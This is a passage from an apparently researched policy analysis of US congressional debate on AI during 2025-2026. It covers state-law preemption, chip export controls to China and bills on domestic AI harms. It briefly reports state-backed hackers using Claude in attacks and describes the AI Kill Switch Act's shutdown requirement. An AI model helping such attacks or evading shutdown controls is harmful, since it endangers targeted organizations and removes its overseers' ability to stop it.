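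In July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states only from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. By November Trahan wanted to let states keep stricter rules even on those subjects. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats will control the House from January, so a preemption law will need their agreement.

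### Why warning about China was not enough

Concern about child safety hurt the moratorium most, because it gave Republicans a popular reason to oppose it. Parents were already worried about chatbots and fake nude images, and many states had acted while Congress had not. Blackburn, who had spent three years trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, told Time that Congress had "proven incapable" of regulating the online world. She was also defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. Cruz said the moratorium would not affect that act because it was a law of general application, but the courts could have disagreed.

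Republican state officials objected to losing the power to regulate AI. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the Senate version. Greene said she could not "imagine destroying federalism". Conservative states had their own AI laws, and a ten-year freeze would have outlasted Trump's presidency and perhaps Republican control of Congress.

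Many opponents also distrusted the companies asking for relief. Meta, OpenAI and their investors had obvious reasons to want fewer rules, and under the moratorium voters would have had to rely on the companies' restraint for a decade. Within the industry, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who often warns about China, called the moratorium too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard.

Cruz could not dismiss these Republicans as soft on China. Blackburn was among the Senate's leading China hawks. Josh Hawley, another opponent, had introduced the bill that could have sent people to prison for trading AI technology with China. Steve Bannon, who had predicted that China would unite a divided country, campaigned against the moratorium. Sanders had ordered a Chinese-owned seed company to sell its farmland in Arkansas. They agreed with Cruz about the threat but did not think it justified blocking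 state laws such as Tennessee's protections for singers.

Some of them objected less to preemption itself. In December 2025 Blackburn proposed her own national framework, which would override some state laws and add protections for children and artists. This fits the view that the moratorium failed largely because it offered nothing in place of the laws it would have suspended. But Democrats opposed later versions that offered more, so a better offer might not have been enough.

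### The argument that rules help America win

Some people see the Chinese threat as a reason to regulate American AI companies, because China can use their products in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulation a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that companies were manipulating him to get competitors with open models regulated out of existence.

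Security is the most convincing part of this argument. If Chinese spies steal an American model, the United States immediately loses much of its lead. The California law and the Great American AI Act both require large developers to explain how they guard their models against theft. Such rules could slow China a good deal while slowing companies only slightly, although a company may publish a plan and carry it out poorly.

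A second version is about trust and standards. Smith told Cruz's committee that the country whose technology the world adopted most widely would win the race, and that the United States needed to earn global trust. He noted that many American companies follow European privacy rules everywhere because Congress never wrote a national law, and agreed with Todd Young that other countries might also set AI standards without the United States. There is little evidence that customers reward safety, though. DeepSeek's downloads soared in 2025 despite its models' weak security, and buyers seem to care more about price.

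### Do state laws slow American laboratories?

The preemption argument holds only if state laws delay the leading American developers by an amount that matters when Chinese developers are roughly four to eight months behind. Compliance costs alone are unlikely to cause such a delay. Suppose a developer hires 50 people at $500,000 a year each to comply with state safety laws. The $25 million annual cost would be a substantial burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, at 5 percent of that revenue, but only about an eighth of one percent for a company with $20 billion. California's frontier safety law places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it does not require them to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

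Compliance can cost even less in practice. Bullock points out that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare, general document. He thinks the law demands too little, but a law that a company can satisfy so easily is not making it lose the race with China. The larger developers were publishing safety plans before California required them.

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of rules.

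- California's privacy agency put the first-year cost of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits at about $3.5 billion, then at $1.2 billion after it narrowed them in 2025. Tens of thousands of businesses share that cost, and Bullock expects the Great American AI Act would override part of the rules.
- The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of European regulation, estimated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers whose figures it had used replied that it had applied them to far more AI than the law's strict rules covered.

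These costs fall mainly on businesses that use AI, such as employers, lenders and insurers, as the costs of Colorado's law did. The companies racing Chinese laboratories pay little of them. Supporters of preemption can still agree with Smith that adoption decides the race, and argue that a bank facing several different state laws may put off using AI. This argument is stronger than the one about laboratories, but nobody has measured the effect, and a bank in Colorado has to follow the same law whether it runs a Chinese or an American model.

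The record since California's law took effect in January 2026 offers little support for the warning either. Anthropic announced Mythos three months later. The government action that hurt an American laboratory most was federal. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. But the California law has been in effect for less than a year, which cannot settle the matter, and states may pass much heavier laws. Fifty different testing or licensing regimes would be a real problem for any developer.

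### What China requires of its own companies

China regulates AI more heavily than any American state. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot able to influence opinion. They must also use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

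Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in its metadata. That December the regulator proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a human to take over when a user mentions suicide, and a guardian's consent for children to use them. American states were passing their own laws on these chatbots at the time.

Lehane was right that Chinese regulators do little for American copyright holders, but Chinese copyright law can apply to AI companies. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held one liable for producing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

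Chinese developers have therefore stayed within months of the American leaders while meeting requirements that Cruz would call command and control. This does not prove that regulation is harmless, because the Chinese rules exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, officials can enforce them loosely when it suits the state, and censorship may well have made Chinese models worse. Much of the burden also comes from political control, which no American legislature has proposed.

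China does have one advantage of the kind Altman and Trump described, since its companies answer to a single set of national rules. The comparison supports a uniform federal law much better than it supports blocking state laws without a federal replacement, as the House voted to do in May 2025.

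## The fight over chip exports to China

The dispute over state AI laws also drew on arguments about China, but limits on selling AI chips to China are a policy about China itself. Nearly everyone in the debate over these limits says the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether selling chips to Chinese companies helps or hurts that goal.

### Deny the chips or sell them

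One side wants to deny China advanced chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of them working together for weeks, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones, so this side expects that each chip the United States withholds will leave Chinese companies and the Chinese military with less computing power. It also expects China to build up its own chip industry as fast as it can, regardless of what the United States sells.

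Leading supporters of this view include the Republican senators Jim Banks of Indiana and Tom Cotton of Arkansas and the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Chuck Schumer. Some groups that want stricter AI rules at home also hold this view. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who opposed overriding state laws, described advanced chips as the foundation of future militaries.

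Supporters of chip sales want China to depend on American technology. Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, its own programming software, and developers who have written years of code for CUDA can't easily switch to another maker's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Two months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. Supporters predict that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will take the customers Nvidia loses, spend the money on better chips and eventually sell them around the world.

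That prediction depends on how short of chips China is. Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips a year and Chinese factories can make one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make, so the imports add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. If Chinese factories could make all three million, each Nvidia chip would replace a Chinese one. The case for selling therefore gets stronger as Chinese output grows.

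Part of the case for chip exports doesn't require selling to China. In his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. The government could pursue both aims by letting companies sell freely to India or the Gulf states but not to China.

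### How the H20 and H200 went on sale

The Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. When the government tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

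Regulators rank chips by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. Regulators also consider how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often limits how quickly AI models running on it can respond to users.

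| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China under the rules of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | License needed |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | License needed, decided case by case |
| Blackwell B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Refused |

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, and that the Commerce Department formalized the case-by-case policy in a rule in January. By the government's measure, the H200 was almost seven times as powerful as the H20.

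Few Chinese companies bought the H200. Chinese officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025. Nvidia said the H200 licenses granted in May 2026 had attracted little interest, and that sales under them made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The company later stopped selling the H200 in China.

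This weakened both sides' arguments. Selling chips can't make China dependent on them if Beijing won't let its companies rely on them. But if the controls were hurting China badly, its companies should have been eager to buy. Lohn's explanation was that Beijing was putting its own chip industry first. Another possible reason is that some Chinese companies could already use better chips by buying from smugglers or renting computing time abroad.

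### The GAIN AI Act and the president

Before the H200 decision, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Banks and Warren, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill, which it passed in October 2025. The Hill (2025) reported that the act then met resistance from the White House, which was moving away from its party's China hawks on chip exports. Nvidia also lobbied against it, and Banks later told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

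Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill in December, along with the proposal to block state AI laws. MeriTalk noted that the act had support from both parties. Trump announced the H200 sales a day after the negotiators released the final text. The Senate passed the bill without the act by 77 votes to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Senators had included the act in their own version two months earlier, but few were ready to hold up the defense bill for it.

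Some Republicans did oppose the president's policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had objected in writing to the H20 sales. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the H200 decision, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. But a committee vote carries little political risk for members, because it does not send a bill to the president. The act's supporters turned to the defense bill again.

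### Chips, trackers and machines

Three bills, each aimed at a different way for China to get computing power, became the hawks' priority in 2026.

Banks, Warren and two other senators from each party introduced the Senate version of the **AI OVERWATCH Act**, which covers chip sales, on April 30. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale was safe and notify Congress 30 days before approving it. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the department would also have had to deny all such licenses until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an AI strategy, and existing licenses would have ended.

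The bill's effect depends on how it defines a covered chip. An amendment that Mast filed with the House Rules Committee in June covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400, if they also had enough performance per square millimeter. The H20 scores 2,368, just under that threshold. But the amendment also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20 has nearly three times that. Nvidia could not have designed another chip to fall just below the processing threshold without also cutting its memory bandwidth, which would have made it much slower at serving users.

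The 30-day notice gives Congress less power than it appears to. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure the president can veto. Congress has had a similar review period for large arms sales for decades and has never used it to block one over a president's objection. The flat ban on the best chips doesn't have this problem, since the president can't approve a sale the law forbids.

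Cotton's **Chip Security Act** would require exporters to build location tracking into advanced chips and to tell the government if an exported chip was diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March, 42 to 0. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have given the Commerce Department a year to require such tracking.

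One proposed way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted computer send it a signal and time the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so if a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. No part of mainland China is that close. The check doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

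The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the defense act. The council argued that even the impression of American government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Such distrust would be a real drawback if the aim is for the world to run on American chips, but it has to be weighed against the smuggling that tracking is supposed to catch.

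**The MATCH Act** would have the Commerce and State Departments press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate with Schumer and one more senator from each party. Its main targets are ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. China still buys ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government objected on its behalf.

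Beijing condemned the three bills in July, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had been steering companies away from Nvidia's chips, so it was probably protesting to defend its access to the foreign machines its own chip industry needs.

### A bipartisan measure on a stalled bill

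In July 2026 the managers of the Senate defense bill agreed to include all three bills in a package of amendments. They shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The administration had not yet taken a public position.

The chip measures had broader support than the defense bill that carried them, which was in trouble for other reasons. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, House leaders had arranged to attach a Republican bill on voter eligibility to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate.

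Democrats then used Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to press for votes on the chip bills. Schumer, the minority leader, said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and was the first president to negotiate away export controls. Warren wanted Congress to set chip policy by law, and wanted Huang kept away from the talks with Xi. The White House answered that Democrats had said nothing when Biden let critical technology go abroad.

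Each side had a point. Biden let Nvidia sell chips designed to fit under his limits, but he tightened those limits repeatedly, and Trump approved a far more powerful chip in return for a share of the sales revenue. Schumer's complaint about delay was weaker, since Republicans had already accepted the three measures and his own party had helped stall the bill containing them.

The politics shifted again in November, after revelations that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Huang resigned and was reinstated the same month. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described a new Commerce rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

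The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on December 3. Its chair, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, told anyone looking for bipartisanship "in a broken political environment" that they had found it, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had met no American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

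Huang said at the hearing that he now supported Banks's legislation. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. A Republican committee was now prepared to compel a member of Trump's cabinet to testify about a company the president had publicly supported. The article also reports that during Huang's absence Trump had called him twice and Vice President JD Vance had offered Nvidia's board assurances about his return.

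Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and he gave it shortly before the hearing. The scandal seems to have helped, but it can't be the main reason for the agreement, because senior senators had accepted the same measures in July.

### What the December text restricts

Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 has been part of the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and its House counterpart released the negotiated bill for fiscal year 2027 on December 8. Four days earlier, Faisal (2026) had described most of the agreed chip terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

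| Measure | Restriction | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern | Ban lasts 18 months |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress gets 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Sales such as the H200 remain possible |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce must require a license for remote use of AI chips | A license requirement, with no outright ban |
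| Chip Security Act | Companies must track the location of chips abroad or monitor their inventory | Either method is enough |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Allies get 150 days to match the limits; servicing needs a license instead of being banned |

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still stop companies from using American technology in several important tools that they can now sell to China.

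If Trump signed the bill in December, the Blackwell ban would expire around June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. The government was already refusing to license Blackwell sales, so the ban would change little at first, except that Trump could no longer offer the chips as a concession in talks with Xi. The license requirement for remote use may have more immediate effect, because Chinese companies have been using chips that way.

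As of December 8, the bill was not law. The House could vote on it that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to act.

The same bill would keep Chinese cars out of the United States until at least 2042. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the car ban, which protects them from competitors, while the chip measures restrict sales that American companies want to make. The chip measures are therefore better evidence that the China consensus can hold despite opposition from a powerful industry, though the chip industry won a shorter ban and looser rules on servicing.

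Some of the bill's AI provisions concern the armed forces' own use of AI and are not directly about China. The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a pilot program for automated tools that protect the data in military AI systems, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a plan for drone units and autonomous equipment. The bill also has divisions on water projects and forests.

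### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, he said no company could stop this alone, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That last claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it leaves open how carefully the company checked.

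On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, which have the same rated processing performance as the H200, they would have had the processing performance of about 940,000 H20s, close to the million or so that analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally in China that year.

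This is only a rough guide because the range is so wide, but it suggests that smuggling could undo a good part of what the controls were achieving. It also supports one point made by those who want to deny China the chips, since Chinese buyers would not pay smugglers' prices for chips they could easily replace with Huawei's.

Chip rental is harder to measure. Scott described reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, 369 to 22, to bring such access under export controls, which suggests that closing this gap was never very controversial among members.

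### Chinese factories and Chinese laboratories

China's output of AI chips is still small compared with Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that autumn said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips for 2025 would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and predicted a drop to 2 percent by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved faster. McGuire favors strict controls, but Kessler, who also gave a low estimate, worked for an administration that was about to loosen them.

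These estimates make chipmaking machines look more important than finished chips. Huawei can design a competitive chip, but Chinese factories struggle to make it in large numbers without the best foreign equipment. Huawei had partly got around this by having Taiwan's TSMC make chips for it through an intermediary, which American controls were supposed to prevent. If the MATCH Act works, it will keep Chinese output low for longer. The case for selling chips to China will improve if allies resist or Chinese toolmakers catch up.

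Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Chinese owners have reason to hide clusters built with smuggled chips, so China's share may have been higher. Even so, the gap in computing power was much wider than the short lag between the two countries' models would suggest.

Supporters of chip sales can argue that four years of controls have given the US a lead of only a few months. Opponents can reply that the lead would be shorter without the controls, or that Chinese developers have kept up partly by copying American models and using chips they were not supposed to have. Nobody has a good way to measure what would have happened without the controls. Test scores also don't measure how many people a model can serve or how many experiments its developer can run, and a chip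 shortage would probably affect these first.

Chinese developers have described such a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese news outlet in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their newest model lagged behind the leading American ones in world knowledge because they had used less computing power to train it. A month later Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's AI work, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research while his own used most of its supply to serve customers.

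## Bills on AI harms at home

If the China threat narrative crowds out other questions, the effect should be visible in how Congress handles AI harms inside the United States, such as fake nude images, chatbots that befriend children, software that rejects job applicants and American models that their makers fail to control. Debates about selling chips to China are a weaker test because they would focus on China anyway. Hearings offer some evidence, because members choose what to ask about, and what happened to the bills offers more.

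### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal chaired them, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The 21 witnesses, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, testified for about 15 hours in all.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, searched this testimony for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators then repeated. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a general view of AI, and grouped the passages by theme. She modeled her analysis partly on political theorist Langdon Winner's account of a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. The machine eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, but when an organization of farm workers sued,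 many people dismissed the critics as enemies of progress.

Leach found three recurring ideas. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but senators tended to leave out such cautions. Blumenthal, for example, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. The second is that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

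The third idea, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies build technology that carries the country's values, and that regulating them lightly is the American way. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), contrasted China's "state-driven approach" with the American "market-driven approach" and warned senators against copying Chinese rules. Dally asked them to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said China insisted that its AI reinforce the Communist Party's values, and he wanted to promote AI that strengthened democracy. Leach argues that such talk makes it harder to criticize the companies.

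Leach's examples support a narrower conclusion about China. Only Gupta clearly used China to argue against a kind of regulation, and he added that "something needs to be done". Coons was asking what values AI should have, which is compatible with strict rules, and he was a lead sponsor of a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and faces. In the passages Leach quotes, Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for protecting innovation and small companies without mentioning China.

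The method limits the study further. Leach chose and coded the passages without a second reader to check her judgment, and she doesn't count how often each idea came up. She also writes that ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, but her own table lists 21 witnesses. The table labels eight of them simply as industry and shows five more with a current or former tie to it. Those five include well-known critics of the companies, such as Helen Toner, who had argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that regulating AI would not set the United States back against China.

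Leach is also too harsh in describing Blumenthal as unwilling to consider rules that would limit the companies. In September 2023, between the second and third hearings, he and Hawley published a plan that called for licensing the developers of advanced models and restricting the transfer of AI technology to China, so they saw no conflict between the two policies.

### What members talk about

No one appears to have published a count of how often China, jobs, discrimination, fraud or children come up in congressional hearings on AI. Such a count would be the most direct test of whether attention to China crowds out the other topics in debate. The available substitutes measure something slightly different.

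The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used Anthropic's Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI, and an OpenAI model to score how far China drove each member's views, from 0 (not mentioned or not relevant) to 100 (the only motive). Most members who had spoken about AI brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely to mention only China. Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members. The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy, and members' collected statements may differ from what they say in hearings.

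In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from June 2026, journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by hand and emailed them to check the results. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Keeping pace with China was a recurring theme among Republicans. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue" as well as an economic and security one. Other Republicans gave reasons unrelated to China. Tom McClintock of California, for example, thought less government involvement was better.

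Research on other countries suggests that legislators can neglect AI's effects on workers without being in a race with China. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1 percent of speeches were about AI and work. Of the policy responses speakers mentioned, 55 percent involved promoting AI and investing in it, 22 percent regulating or restricting it, and 2 percent compensating workers who lost out. Governing parties were more favorable to AI than the opposition. Worry about falling behind other countries may still have influenced many of these speeches, because the study counted competitiveness among the reasons for promoting AI and did not separate out China.

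Congressional committees have held hearings on many AI harms. According to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2023 or 2024, one subcommittee had already examined subjects including threats to privacy, AI-made images of child sexual abuse and biased algorithms. In late 2025, committees held hearings on chatbots, on AI and biological weapons, and on China's challenge to American leadership in AI. China was one subject among several, so the charge that it pushed the others off the agenda is weak.

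### A law that did not need China

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the clearest counterexample. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

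Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. They argued for it by citing victims such as Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude pictures of her. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them, and succeeded only after Cruz's office intervened. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and large technology companies supported it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

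The vote was about as lopsided as any on the standalone China bills. Digital rights groups warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed, and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the bill "ripe for abuse". Three days after Trump signed it, the House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz went on to defend the moratorium as necessary to beat China, so he treated fake nude images as a separate problem from the AI race.

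The act was an easy case for Congress. It protected sympathetic victims and punished people who abuse AI, without telling AI companies how to build their models. Its sponsor chaired the Senate committee responsible for it. Bills that regulate AI products have done worse, even when they also protect children.

### Chatbots and children

In September 2025 Hawley held a hearing at which parents whose teenage children had died by suicide described how chatbots had encouraged the suicides. In October he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners) for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and require chatbots to tell users regularly that they are not human. It would also impose criminal fines on companies that knowingly offered minors chatbots that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide.

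The bill was still a proposal in mid-September 2026, when NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) discussed child protection as a possible area of agreement. In June, Utah Republican John Curtis and California Democrat Adam Schiff had introduced a similar bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In August, the Senate Commerce Committee also unanimously approved a package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", which let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot. Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) reported that the package faced the same dispute with the House as the Kids Online Safety Act, over whether companies should have a legal duty to prevent harm.

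Opponents of these bills had arguments that did not involve China. Alex Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, criticized lawmakers for borrowing age checks and bans from social media policy, where she thought they had failed. She preferred parental controls, transparency and narrow safeguards, and worried that nearly 100 state chatbot bills would create a patchwork of rules. Rules on companion chatbots for children do little to slow the development of the most capable models, so these bills should have moved quickly if China were the main obstacle to AI rules, but they ran into other obstacles.

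### Jobs and automated decisions

Bills on AI's effect on jobs have made less progress. In November 2025, Hawley and Virginia Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large employers to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. A month earlier, Bernie Sanders had released a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, a much more divisive idea.

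The No Robot Bosses Act, which Democrats have introduced more than once, would require employers to test and disclose the software they use to make employment decisions, and would bar them from relying on it alone to hire or fire. Suppose a program scores a woman's job application low because she took three years off to raise children, and the employer rejects her without anyone reading the application. She may have a discrimination claim under existing law, but she is unlikely to bring one if she doesn't know a program made the decision.

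Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee hearing lays bare partisan divide over AI's workplace risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of a hearing that April, describes an argument over whether to protect innovation or workers. Citizen Portal's summaries can contain errors, but this one fits the pattern NOTUS found. The parties have argued about employers' duties for a century, and bills that let workers sue or make employers keep records would probably divide them even if China were not an issue. Even so, 70 percent of respondents in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier, according to Roll Call.

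### Bills on the most capable models

China should matter most in the debate over frontier models, the most capable ones, because rules for them could in principle slow American companies in their race with China. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program before release. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

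The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 after their broader draft met resistance, relies more on the companies and on private auditors. Developers would publish model cards (descriptions of what a model can do and how it was tested) and risk management frameworks, hire independent auditors, and report serious incidents. These duties increase with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Obernolte's office.

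Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

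| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Punish publishing intimate images without consent; make platforms remove them | Law since May 2025 |
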